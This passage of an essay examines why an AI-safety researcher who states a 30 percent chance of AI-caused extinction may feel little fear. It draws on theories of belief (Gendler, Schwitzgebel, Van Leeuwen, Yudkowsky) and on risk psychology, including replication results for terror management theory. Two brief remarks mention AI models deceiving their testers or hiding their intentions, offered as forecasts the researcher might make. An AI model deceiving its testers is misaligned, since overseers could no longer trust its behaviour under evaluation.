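The word has spread beyond philosophy. LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, defines an alief as a "belief-like attitude, behavior, or expectation" that can coexist with a contradictory belief. This is broader than Gendler's definition, which includes a readiness to act but not the behaviour itself. LessWrong's definition also includes expectations, which need not involve any feeling or urge.

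The LessWrong entry also explains the name as a pun on the psychological theory of two systems of thought, with aliefs in the fast system 1 and beliefs in the slow system 2. Gendler herself explains the name in *Alief and Belief* by saying that aliefs are associative, automatic and arational. The LessWrong entry also credits her with "cesire", an implicit counterpart of desire, but she only suggests the word in a footnote and says she has no idea what sort of attitude it might be.

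One commenter in an online discussion of AI risk uses "alief" loosely. He is responding to *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith by someone whose gut had recently caught up with his stated views on AI, and who suffered for it. The commenter says that people who want to make bold intellectual advances do well to act as if they were overconfident, and that he tries to "alieve" more in his own abilities while keeping his beliefs accurate. He seems to mean confidence, and he doesn't mention anything that triggers it. He is closer to Gendler in trying to cultivate the feeling openly. She thinks people can't simply choose their aliefs but can use tricks to develop them while knowing exactly what they are doing.

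The post talks about "gut" beliefs and describes Carlsmith as comparing the probability a person gives something on a gut level with the one she gives it on reflection. A gut probability is more like a second, less considered estimate, which a good argument might well change. It is not an alief in Gendler's sense, because an alief is a reaction, like flinching, with no probability attached. The post's author also says he has always been good at acting on beliefs that he didn't feel. If he is right about himself, a missing alief doesn't stop at least some people from acting on a belief.

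## In-between belief: when judgement and habits disagree

Gendler thinks belief and alief are separate states, so the researcher can fully believe in the danger and still react as if she were safe. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks this makes believing too easy. He counts a person's habits and gut reactions as part of what she believes, along with her considered opinions. When these conflict, there may be no simple answer to whether she believes something.

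### Matching a profile

Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account of belief. A disposition is a tendency to do something in the right circumstances, as a glass tends to break when dropped. In *How In-Between Cases of Belief Differ* (2015), he writes that believing something means matching a "dispositional stereotype" well enough. This stereotype is a profile of how a typical believer tends to act and react, outwardly and inwardly, other things being equal.

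The idea goes back to Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 described a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She readily says so to herself and others, agrees with people who say the same, objects when someone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, pictures accidents and warns other skaters. Ramsey would have judged her belief by how she skates, and Hume, at least at first, by how vividly she pictures the accident. Ryle counted both as part of the belief, along with her speech and reasoning.

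A missing item doesn't always count against the belief. The skater may warn nobody because the sun is in her eyes and she can't see the others, or because she would enjoy watching them fall in. But if we excused every exception, anyone could count as believing anything. Schwitzgebel concludes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that some people really have only part of a profile. He had already argued in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that such people are common, and that neither "believes" nor "fails to believe" describes them quite accurately. He compares them to a computer that rarely crashes except after printing. He would call it stable if his son wanted to play games on a plane, but not if a friend wanted to print her dissertation, and the most accurate answer is to describe when it crashes.

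One of Schwitzgebel's main examples is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues, sincerely and often, that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term the Black students never look bright to her. A good comment from one of them surprises her more than the same comment from a white student would, and her bias affects her grading. She may know this about herself and try to correct it. Someone predicting which side she will take in a debate can say she believes the races are equally intelligent, but a Black student deciding whether to take her class would do better to assume she doesn't. Schwitzgebel thinks neither answer is right in general.

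### The researcher's profile

The belief in question is that there is a 30 percent chance AI will cause human extinction. The researcher doesn't claim to believe that it will, since she thinks it probably won't. Ryle's skater, who believes the ice is dangerously thin, is a good model for this because dangerously thin ice may also hold.

| What the skater tends to do | What the researcher does | Match |
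|---|---|---|
| Say that there is a danger | Says 30 percent | Yes |
| Object when someone denies it | Unknown, but likely given her job | Probably |
| Draw conclusions from it | Concluded that safety work was worth a pay cut | Yes, at least once |
| Act warily | Changed jobs, but saves for retirement, as her figure allows | Mostly |
| Shudder | Sleeps well, and wept on one evening | Rarely |
| Picture accidents | Unknown, except perhaps on that evening | Unclear |
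| Warn others | Unknown outside work | Unclear |

She mostly lacks the feeling, and that alone may not make her an in-between case. Schwitzgebel accepts that Gendler's visitor on the glass walkway believes the floor will hold, since the visitor departs only narrowly from the profile of that belief and arguably has an excuse. Juliet departs widely from the profile of the belief she professes, and even her judgements about particular people go against what she says.

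If the researcher's calm is limited to her nerves, she is like the visitor. If it extends to her reasoning, she is more like Juliet. For example, when a friend asks whether his eight-year-old should aim for medical school, she might think about fees and grades but never about whether there will be medical schools. Or she might be surprised every time a model deceives its testers, although her own arguments predicted this. Schwitzgebel would treat these lapses as better evidence of what she believes than how well she sleeps.

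Her case is harder to judge than the skater's, because people know from experience how someone who fears thin ice behaves. Hardly anyone has believed in a 30 percent chance of extinction within ten years, so it is unclear how a typical believer would behave, and perhaps they would sleep well too.

Schwitzgebel also allows that a person's dispositions can all match a belief for a moment and then stop doing so. He suggests that Ben, the driver who keeps heading for the closed bridge, may fully believe it is closed while he is reading the email. The researcher may likewise have fully believed in the danger on the evening she wept and returned to in-between belief by the weekend, though her credence could have been 0.3 the whole time.

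In-between belief differs from moderate confidence, and even someone who says 99 percent could be in between. Schwitzgebel argues that dispositions vary in too many ways for a single number to capture. Two people could both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 30 percent and accept the same bets, while one lies awake and the other doesn't.

However, the account describes the researcher's calm without explaining it. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) points out that Schwitzgebel himself calls his account superficial, because it identifies belief with patterns in what people do and feel, whereas "deep" accounts identify it with whatever causes those patterns. Schwitzgebel has also worried whether his account leaves room for beliefs to cause behaviour. He has not given it up, though. His publication list includes a chapter titled "Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism,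 Boo!" in a 2026 book on belief.

### Rival accounts

Many philosophers would say that Juliet simply believes in equality. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne calls the view that people believe what they say, even when their behaviour conflicts with it, "intellectualism". Gendler holds a view of this kind. An intellectualist would say that the researcher believes there is a 30 percent chance if she sincerely judges that there is, and would explain her calm some other way.

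Schwitzgebel thinks she exaggerates how much better beliefs respond to evidence than habits do. When he starts parking in a new place, he may walk towards it after work without having to think. But he suspects that many liberals would be very slow to change their minds about racial equality if good evidence began to go against it. Similarly, someone whose job and friendships are tied to a high p(doom) might revise that number more slowly than their feelings change.

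Schwitzgebel admits that the dispute is partly about words, but he thinks the choice of words matters. If sincere judgement were enough for belief, people could congratulate themselves too early. He says that he values family over work, yet he leaves home early, returns late and is more elated by his own rising prestige than by his son's successes at school. Asked whether he really believes what he says, he answers "kind of". In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues that requiring behaviour to match judgement encourages this sort of self-examination.

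Aaron Zimmerman also thinks Juliet has no racist belief, but for a different reason. In *Belief: A Pragmatic Picture* (2018), he holds that a person believes the information that is ready to guide what she does when she is attentive and in control. Someone who has just moved house may give her old address when asked where she lives. Zimmerman thinks she answers out of habit and doesn't believe what she says. He would likewise disregard the researcher's sleep and look at what she does deliberately, such as taking the pay cut.

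Mandelbaum (2019), in *Assimilation and control*, objects that beliefs guide distracted behaviour too. In one of his examples, people are told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When they have to give the ball's price instantly, while also memorising a pattern of dots, they often say 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, but even the wrong one depends on prices they read seconds earlier, so it can't be a habit. About 90 percent give the same answer when they have time to think. Mandelbaum also cites an experiment in which reward signals in smokers' brains depended on whether they thought their cigarettes contained nicotine, not on whether the cigarettes did. If beliefs affect even responses like these, the researcher's calm may be evidence of what she believes after all.

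Langland-Hassan (2021), in *Review of Aaron Z. Zimmerman's Belief*, raises another objection with the example of a murderer who pretends to be innocent for years. Everything he deliberately does is consistent with innocence, and only a polygraph reveals his guilt. Zimmerman could answer that the murderer still privately reasons from the fact of his guilt. But Zimmerman also thinks people have much choice about what they believe, and Langland-Hassan sees no reason, on that view, why the murderer couldn't choose to reason as if he were innocent. Similarly, someone could build a career on a danger that she privately dismissed. Her involuntary reactions might be the best evidence that she dismissed it, but Zimmerman's definition excludes them.

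Unlike the intellectualists, David Hunter thinks people can have "alienated" beliefs, which guide how they act and react even though they judge them to be false. On this view, Juliet believes that Black people are less intelligent. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this, because Juliet's reflective moments are rare, but he objects that it leaves out which side she would take in an argument. Hunter's view fits the researcher less well than Juliet, because a belief that all will be well might explain why the researcher sleeps soundly, but not why she took a pay cut.

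Darrell Rowbottom thinks that the degree of belief itself changes. In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, he discusses people who profess that death is not bad but tremble when it seems imminent, and suggests that their confidence may be highly sensitive to context. The researcher might have a credence of 0.3 at the office and 0.1 at home. Schwitzgebel replies that Juliet can have a racist reaction at the very moment she judges that the races are equal. She might, for example, undervalue a Black student's essay while accepting its egalitarian conclusion. The loan from the discussion of Ramsey could help settle which account fits the researcher. If at work she would take £43 now in return for a promise to repay £100, but at home she would hold out for £55, Rowbottom is probably right about her.

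### Reflective beliefs

Other writers think the word "belief" covers several kinds of mental state. The anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguishes intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Intuitive beliefs, such as the belief that there is a wall ahead, come from perception and unconscious inference, and people use them without noticing they have them. People hold a reflective belief because other beliefs support it, such as the belief that a teacher is reliable or that an argument is sound. They may only half understand it, as many people half understand the claim that space is curved.

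The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that reflective beliefs often have little effect on behaviour. One of his examples is the 2016 rumour that powerful Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a pizza restaurant in Washington. One man went there with a rifle to free them, but most people who said they believed the rumour took no such action. Someone who had heard children screaming through the wall would at least have called the police.

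In these terms, a belief that AI may cause extinction almost always starts out as reflective, since nobody has seen an AI take over the world. Most of what people know about physics is reflective too, so this is no reason to doubt the belief. Reflective beliefs can also guide action, as when a surgeon who has never seen a bacterium washes her hands. Sperber's distinction suggests that the researcher might use her belief when she stops to think, as when she took the pay cut, and rely on intuitive beliefs about her street and her bed for the rest of the day. Mercier's claim applies better to someone who gives the same number but has never changed a plan because of it.

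### Religious credence

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, divides beliefs differently. He gives factual beliefs, such as that there are almonds in the cupboard, three distinguishing features:

- They guide behaviour in every setting where they are relevant. Children who were pretending that a piece of modelling dough was a cookie were surprised when an adult really bit into it, so they must have gone on believing that it was dough.
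- They fill in the background for other thoughts. Someone who imagines Michelangelo's *David* falling into the sea will probably imagine it sinking, because she believes that marble sinks.
- They tend to disappear when the evidence goes against them.

Religious credences generally lack these features. People act on them mainly in special settings and feel they ought to live by them. Believers freely add details to these credences and may give them up when they lose faith in a leader. Van Leeuwen cites a study of people leaving cults, in which a conflict of values, such as discovering that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the last stage of doubt in 71 percent of cases.

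Van Leeuwen insists that an attitude's subject matter doesn't determine what kind of attitude it is. A student who misreads a history book may factually believe that Mao's policies caused no famine, while a committed Maoist may have a religious credence with the same content. So two people who both give AI catastrophe a 30 percent chance could hold different kinds of attitude. If someone mentions extinction only among people who share her fears, and abandons the idea when an admired leader disgraces himself, Van Leeuwen could classify her p(doom) as close to a religious credence. Inventing detailed takeover scenarios would not be enough for that, because people also invent details for hypotheses.

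Moderate confidence can look much the same, however. Schwitzgebel's review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, discusses a churchgoer who said in religious settings that a shock from a coffeemaker was a demonic attack, but who also repaired it. Van Leeuwen thinks such behaviour suggests that people don't factually believe what they say. Schwitzgebel replies that it shows only that they aren't completely certain. Someone who was 75 percent sure of the demon might sensibly repair the machine. This reply is even stronger for the researcher at 30 percent, since she thinks the ordinary future she plans for is more likely than not. It would do less to explain why someone who put the chance of imminent extinction at 99.9 percent lived an entirely ordinary life.

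Schwitzgebel also asks why people feel they have to reconcile their religious credences with their factual beliefs if the two are different attitudes. People can imagine that the Earth is young while believing that it is old, without being bothered by the mismatch. Carlsmith was bothered that his gut feelings disagreed with his stated view of AI, and he wondered whether the argument was wrong. His reaction would make little sense if his stated view had been a kind of make-believe.

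Neil Levy rejects Van Leeuwen's division. *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (Levy, 2017) surveys evidence that many non-religious beliefs also influence people more in some settings than in others, and that religious ones often guide behaviour everywhere. He thinks a belief's influence depends on how intuitive the claim seems in a given setting, which depends heavily on how easily the mind processes it there. On this view, the danger from AI might seem intuitive to the researcher among colleagues and far-fetched at a family dinner, without being a different kind of belief. *Two paradigms for religious representation* (Van Leeuwen, 2017) replies that Levy misrepresents what Van Leeuwen means by factual belief and that Levy's theory fits poorly with much research on religion. *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (Levy, 2024) adds that what religious people believe, rather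 than their attitude to it, often explains why they don't act as expected. Levy argues much the same about people who say the Earth is flat.

### Belief in belief

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long warned about AI, described another possibility in "Belief in Belief" (2007), an essay that is not about AI. He took the phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Yudkowsky retells the astronomer Carl Sagan's story about a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing, he says it makes no sound. When they propose throwing flour into the air to reveal its outline, he says flour passes straight through it.

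Yudkowsky points out that the man who says there is a dragon in his garage knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so some part of him must expect exactly what he would see in an empty garage. But he isn't necessarily lying. He may think it is good or proper to believe in the dragon, and so sincerely think that he does.

Someone could believe in p(doom) in this way if she thinks that intelligent or caring people worry about AI, says 30 percent because she wants to be one of them, and still expects everything that a sceptic expects. But the comparison with the dragon is limited, because even someone who really gives extinction a 30 percent chance within ten years may expect next year to look fairly normal, and so can say in advance that a quiet year would barely change her mind. A person would be more like the man with the dragon if nothing that could happen before the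 catastrophe would change her mind.

### Telling them apart

These accounts suggest asking what specific experiences the researcher anticipates. She could write down the probability that the next model will hide its intentions from its testers, or that a new safety method will keep working on a stronger model. If all her forecasts of this sort match a sceptic's, belief in belief becomes more plausible. Her surprise at the results is better evidence than her forecasts, since surprise is harder to fake.

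What changes her estimate also matters. A factual belief should move down as well as up, so good news about safety methods should lower her estimate at least a little. If it changes only when a famous researcher announces a new figure, she may be deferring to someone who knows more, which is reasonable and common with reflective beliefs. But if she defers because of his standing in her group, and would ignore the same argument from an outsider, her estimate looks more like a religious credence.

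Finally, one could check whether she keeps the belief when she is away from people who share it. She may not mention it to her grandmother to avoid upsetting her, which Schwitzgebel would count as an excuse. Her private decisions are therefore more informative than her conversation. The pay cut is weaker evidence than it seems, because it also brought her into a group that admires such sacrifices. It would be better evidence if the danger affected a choice the group will never hear about, such as whether to put off a trip with her sister until they are both sixty.

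## Why a stated probability arouses little fear

People mostly fear what they can picture, what is about to happen and what has hurt them before. A 30 percent chance of extinction within ten years is none of these, which may be enough to explain why the researcher sleeps well, whether or not she fully believes in the danger. Some psychologists think people have defences against the thought of death, and she may also be using them.

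### Two reactions to the same risk

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) reviewed evidence that people's feelings about a risk can differ from their judgment of it. Most theories of decision-making had allowed only for what they called "anticipated" emotions, which people expect to have later, such as regret after losing a bet. They were more interested in "anticipatory" emotions, such as the dread someone feels now about something that may happen later. The researcher may know that she would be terrified if an AI began killing people, yet feel no terror tonight.

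On their account, a judgement of risk depends mainly on how likely the possible outcomes are and how bad they would be. Feelings respond to these too, but differently, and they also depend on how vividly a person can imagine the outcome, how soon it would happen, whether she has been through anything like it, and whether evolution has prepared humans to fear it. Her fear and her estimate can therefore each change without the other changing.

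Feeling and judgement still influence each other. In one study, people who had just read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates of the risk of dying from causes such as floods and disease than people who had read happy ones. The researcher's calm might similarly be keeping her estimate down. Loewenstein and colleagues think that when feeling and judgement conflict, feeling often determines what people do, as when someone with a phobia avoids something she knows is harmless. The researcher's pay cut seems to be an exception, since she took it despite her calm.

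### What makes a danger frightening

People react less strongly to reading that Jack died of injuries in a car accident than to reading that a lorry rolled onto his car and crushed his skull. Vividness can also affect what people will pay. In one experiment, participants offered more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause, which would include terrorism.

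"Extinction from AI" is more like the bare report of Jack's death, since it doesn't describe how anyone dies. Some people who warn about AI say that nobody can know how a much more intelligent system would kill us, just as a beginner can't predict how a chess champion will win. That may be a good reason not to rely on any particular scenario, but it leaves people with nothing to imagine. When Carlsmith asked how to picture it, the only answer he got was "whirling knives".

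Flood insurance is hard to sell even with large subsidies, but people are much more likely to buy it if they have been in a flood or know someone who has. Loewenstein and colleagues report that this effect remains after allowing for how likely people think another flood is, so experience seems to do more than raise their estimate of the risk.

Fear also grows as a danger gets closer. In one experiment, people told to expect a strong electric shock in 12 minutes had lower heart rates than those told to expect it in 3 or 6 minutes. In another study, nine students agreed to tell a joke in front of their class a week later for $1. Six backed out when the time came, while none of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. These delays are far shorter than ten years, so the studies give only a rough idea of how fear of AI might change over time. But a forecast that something may happen in the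 next ten years doesn't give people a specific date to fear.

Evolution may also have made some fears easier to learn than others. Monkeys raised in a laboratory quickly learned to fear snakes after watching a film of another monkey reacting to one with fear, but a similar film with a flower in place of the snake did not make them fear flowers. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people may judge a danger new to our species to be serious long before they fear it. Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub may help arouse fear because people readily learn to fear animals like tigers.

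### From 10 to 30 percent

In several experiments, people waited through a countdown after hearing how strong an electric shock might be and how likely they were to get it. The threat of a stronger shock produced more arousal, which the experimenters measured by heart rate and sweating. The probability made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues think this is because people respond to a mental image of the outcome. Someone who imagines winning the lottery has much the same image whether the odds are one in ten thousand or one in ten million.

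Rottenstreich and Hsee, in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), argue that probability matters less when an outcome arouses more emotion. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment from an earlier version of the paper that asked participants the most they would pay to avoid a risk. To avoid losing $20, they would pay $1 if the chance was 1 percent and $18 if it was 99 percent. To avoid a brief but painful electric shock, they would pay $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent. Making the shock 99 times as likely raised the amount they would pay by less than half.

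FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists only one for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, and it failed. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tested a related prediction about pleasant outcomes, that people like an emotionally attractive option more when it is uncertain than when it is certain. They found a very small effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08; psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small). This is evidence against the theory behind the result about shocks, though not a direct test of that result. The countdown experiments don't depend on that theory, because they measured people's bodily reactions rather than their choices.

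Suppose the researcher raises the estimate from 10 percent to 30 percent. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from about 800 million to 2.4 billion. The table compares this increase with what people might pay to avoid the two smaller losses, assuming purely for illustration that the payments rise in a straight line between 1 and 99 percent.

| | At 10% | At 30% | Increase |
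|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from AI | 800 million | 2.4 billion | 200% |
| Payment to avoid losing $20 | $2.56 | $6.03 | 135% |
| Payment to avoid the shock | $7.28 | $7.89 | 8% |

If her fear rose the way the payments for the shock did, she would be about 8 percent more afraid, which she might not notice. In the countdown experiments, arousal didn't rise with probability at all.

Insensitivity to probability can explain why 30 percent feels much like 10 percent to her, but not why she feels so little at either figure. People would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock as to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20. If she feared AI the way people fear a shock, she would have been frightened as soon as she gave extinction even a 1 percent chance. The lack of an image and the distant, uncertain date better explain why her fear is so weak. Because it is so weak,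 even a large proportional increase might leave her calm.

Having no mental image of extinction may also make it easier for the researcher to take its probability into account in her decisions. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing something by feeling from valuing it by calculation, and argue that calculation responds much more steadily to amounts. If extinction from AI stirs as little emotion in her as losing $20, she may respond well to the difference between 10 and 30 percent. For example, she could reduce her pension contributions after raising her estimate, without feeling any more afraid.

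### Why more victims may not mean more feeling

Extinction would kill more people than anyone can imagine, but feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Hsee and Rottenstreich found that people who saw photographs of pandas gave about as much to help one as to help four. In some cases, sympathy may even decrease as the number grows. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues showed 107 students at a Swedish university photographs of one, two or eight children in need, with each child's name and background. For each group size, the students decided how much of 70 Swedish crowns to donate, knowing that one of their decisions, chosen at random, would be carried out.

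On average, participants gave 24.9 crowns for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. The total fell only slightly, but the amount per child fell from about 25 crowns to less than 3. The researchers also measured activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling, which they took as a sign of warm feelings towards the children or about helping them. This activity was highest for one child and much lower for two or eight.

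In another study, which used hypothetical donations, Västfjäll and colleagues found that presenting the children as a family removed the decline. Students offered 31.8 crowns for one child and 20.0 for eight unrelated children, but 32.1 when the same eight appeared in one photograph as a family. Smith, Faro and Burson had earlier found a similar effect with six children. People may feel more for a group if they see it as a single thing. Humanity is also a single thing in a sense, but much harder to picture than a family.

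These results are about sympathy and don't show that fear fades as the number of victims grows. The students' warm feelings declined, but their negative feelings did not, and may have increased slightly. The children were also strangers to the students, whereas the researcher and everyone she loves would be among the victims of extinction.

Other psychologists think people turn away from large numbers of victims to avoid distress, which would be a defence closer to what the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called numbing. Västfjäll and colleagues think this explanation fits their results poorly, because the students gave less when they had fewer warm feelings, while their negative feelings didn't predict how much they gave.

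### Learning about a danger without living through it

People can learn about a risk by reading a description of it or by experiencing its outcomes. In experiments published in 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues had people choose between gambles. Some read the probabilities, while others learned about each gamble by sampling its outcomes. Those who read the probabilities chose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight, and those who sampled chose as if they gave them too little.

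This is partly because small samples often miss rare outcomes. If a bad outcome has a 10 percent chance each time, someone who samples seven times has about a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing it. If she never sees it, she may reasonably conclude from her sample that the gamble is safe.

In 2006 Elke Weber, who co-wrote *Risk as Feelings*, used this distinction to explain why many people were not more afraid of climate change. They had learned about it mostly from scientists' descriptions of gradual, statistical change, and few had suffered serious harm that they blamed on it.

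People have even less experience of AI catastrophe, but many use AI every day and find it useful. If the researcher's 30 percent is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction in any one year is about 3.5 percent, since 0.965¹⁰ is roughly 0.7. Even if she is right, most years would pass without extinction, and anyone alive to look back on them will never have seen it happen. People could still learn something about the risk from smaller AI disasters, as they do about climate change from floods.

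However, Hertwig's results don't clearly predict that the researcher will be calm. She learned her 30 percent from arguments and forecasts, and people who learn about a rare outcome from a description tend to give it too much weight. An outcome with a 30 percent chance isn't especially rare, either. Weber's explanation works best if the researcher's feelings come mostly from her daily experience of AI and her estimate comes mostly from what she has read. That is plausible, but the experiments on gambles measured people's choices rather than their fear.

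### How people judge extinction

Even when people think directly about extinction, many don't treat it as very different from other enormous disasters. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone.

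Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, 80 percent of people dying as worse, and everyone dying as worst. The researchers then asked them which was larger, the difference between the first two outcomes or the difference between the last two. Someone who thinks only about the deaths should choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. Someone who cares more about humanity's whole future should probably choose the second, since humanity could recover if a fifth of people survived.

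Only 23 percent of the British participants who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order chose the step to extinction. The share rose to 50 percent among those reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent among those told that any survivors would have an extremely good future. It was 47 percent when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, although the corresponding increase in an American sample was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate victims and neglect the future that would be lost. These are judgements about how bad extinction would be, but the same focus might affect people's feelings.

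The public doesn't think extinction is especially unlikely. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 185 Americans in 2022 and 143 people in China in 2023 for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). The median American respondent put the chance of extinction from any cause within about a century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15 percent. The median American said the chance would have to be 30 percent for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority. In a later survey, Americans ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare and homelessness but ahead of transport.

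Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. They first asked half of them the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median answer for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but made no significant difference to how people ranked preventing extinction against issues such as education. Training people to multiply probabilities by consequences didn't change their priorities either. People may care more about present suffering than about the distant future, so these results are not clear evidence that they fail to feel the risk.

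People who work on extinction risks may judge them differently. Schubert and colleagues also tested people who considered reducing such risks the most important cause, and reached most of them through a newsletter and social media groups. Without any prompting, 24 of the 28 who ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought the step to extinction was the larger one. The researcher might well agree, in which case she already takes the lost future into account. But people may go into this work because they already see extinction that way, so the result doesn't show that experience changed the participants' judgement.

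It also doesn't show that they feel the difference. Most of the studies in this section tested students or members of the public, often with small sums of money, and experts are probably better at reasoning about probabilities. But the participants in the countdown experiments knew the probability of a shock and their bodies didn't respond to it, so expertise may not be enough to make people's fear match their estimates. Psychologists could test this by measuring safety researchers' heart rates as they read that a forecast they trust has risen from 10 to 30 percent, and again as they read a detailed account of how an AI might kill one family.

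## Terror management: defences against the thought of death

The researcher may also be calm because she is protecting herself. Terror management theory, which social psychologists have tested since the 1980s, holds that people defend themselves against the knowledge that they will die, mostly without noticing. But other laboratories have had trouble reproducing its best-known experiments. Its founders were also thinking of people who die while the rest of humanity survives.

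### From Becker to a testable theory

The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that much of human culture exists to make mortality bearable. He thought people cope by taking part in a "hero system", a set of shared standards that lets them feel they have earned a lasting place in the world. A soldier can earn that place in battle, or a mother by raising a family. Becker drew mostly on psychoanalysis and did no experiments.

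The American psychologists Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski turned Becker's ideas into a theory in 1986. They describe the self-conscious human mind as an adaptation, like a turtle's shell or a bat's radar, but one with a serious side effect. According to the Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory*, humans are disposed to keep themselves alive, as other animals are, but only humans can think about themselves and the future. They therefore realise that they will certainly die, and that it could happen at any time for reasons they can't foresee or control. The wish to live, combined with this knowledge, could produce paralysing terror.

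According to the theory, people manage their terror of death in two ways. They hold a cultural worldview, a shared picture of reality that gives life order and sets standards for a good person. They also maintain self-esteem, the sense that they meet those standards. A worldview may promise literal immortality, such as life in heaven, or symbolic immortality, in which something of a person survives in their children, work or country. Experiments have found some support for the role of self-esteem. When experimenters raised people's self-esteem and then exposed them to physical threats or reminders of death, these people reported less anxiety and showed less bodily arousal than others did.

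The terror is only potential, so the researcher should feel calm if her buffers work, and her calm is not evidence against the theory. Hart (2019) notes that critics still dispute that people hold worldviews and seek self-esteem in order to keep fear of death away. People have many other reasons to want a coherent picture of the world and to think well of themselves.

### Immediate and symbolic defences

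The theory's supporters think people respond to thoughts of death differently depending on whether those thoughts are conscious. *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (1999) calls the responses to conscious thoughts "proximal" defences. People push the thought away, or deny that they are vulnerable and so move death into the distant future. A smoker might tell himself that his grandfather smoked and lived to ninety. *Proximal and Distal Defense* describes people distorting their beliefs so that they seem to have many years left.

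According to terror management theory, when people have stopped thinking about death but the thought is still easily brought to mind, they turn to "distal" defences, which protect their worldview and self-esteem. These defences need not have any logical connection with death. Someone might praise her country or judge a criminal more harshly without realising that the thought of dying had anything to do with it.

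The researcher's immediate defence against a frightening paper about AI might be to tell herself that nothing will happen this year, or that the next safety method will probably work. She doesn't seem to have gone further and pushed the danger beyond her own lifetime, since that would change her stated estimate, and she still says 30 percent within ten years. A symbolic defence might appear an hour later, when she feels unusually proud of her work or unusually irritated by a colleague who thinks it is pointless.

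### The judges

To test the theory, experimenters usually remind some participants of their own deaths, a condition called mortality salience, and see whether they defend their values more strongly than a control group does. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, these participants typically describe the emotions that the thought of dying arouses in them and what they think will happen as they die. The control group answers similar questions about something neutral, like watching television, or unpleasant but harmless, like dental pain.

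Solomon told Social Science Space that the first such study used municipal court judges in Tucson, Arizona. Twenty-two judges read the same file on a woman accused of prostitution and set her bail. Half of them had first answered the questions about death. Those judges set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others.

*Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) reported this experiment and several others. In a repeat with students, thinking about death made only those who already took a fairly negative view of prostitution harsher. In another experiment, students who had thought about death recommended a larger reward for someone who had upheld their values. These results suggest that a reminder of death strengthens whatever values people already hold, rather than simply making them punitive. But the famous comparison of $455 with $50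 comes from just eleven judges in each group.

In 2010 Burke, Martens and Faucher combined 277 experiments from 164 articles and found an average correlation of 0.35 between being reminded of death and defending one's worldview or self-esteem. This is a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations between people who were reminded of death and those who weren't, which is large for social psychology. But an average of published studies can be far too high if researchers mostly publish the experiments that work.

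### Many Labs 4

In the Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues tried to repeat a well-known 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. In the original, Americans who had imagined their own death preferred a pro-American writer to an anti-American one more strongly than people who had imagined watching television. The team wanted to know whether replications fail because the people who run them lack expertise, so some laboratories used instructions that specialists in terror management theory had helped to write, and others designed their own.

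Neither group of laboratories reproduced the effect. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* (Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues) reports an overall difference of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The effect size reported in 2010 is far outside that range.

Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (a co-founder of the theory) objected in 2020 that Klein and colleagues had not followed their own published plan. The three read the plan as requiring at least 40 participants in each condition at each laboratory. When they analysed only the laboratories that met this requirement, they found a significant effect in the expected direction.

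Hoogeveen and colleagues reanalysed the data using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The objectors' strictest selection kept 225 people, about a tenth of the original sample. Their data favoured an effect by a factor of 1.29, which is close to no evidence either way. With 2,211 participants, the data favoured no effect by about 10 to 1. Hoogeveen and colleagues then tried 45 defensible ways of selecting the data. Two favoured an effect, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7, and both used less than half the participants. The choice of participants therefore matters less than the objection implied.

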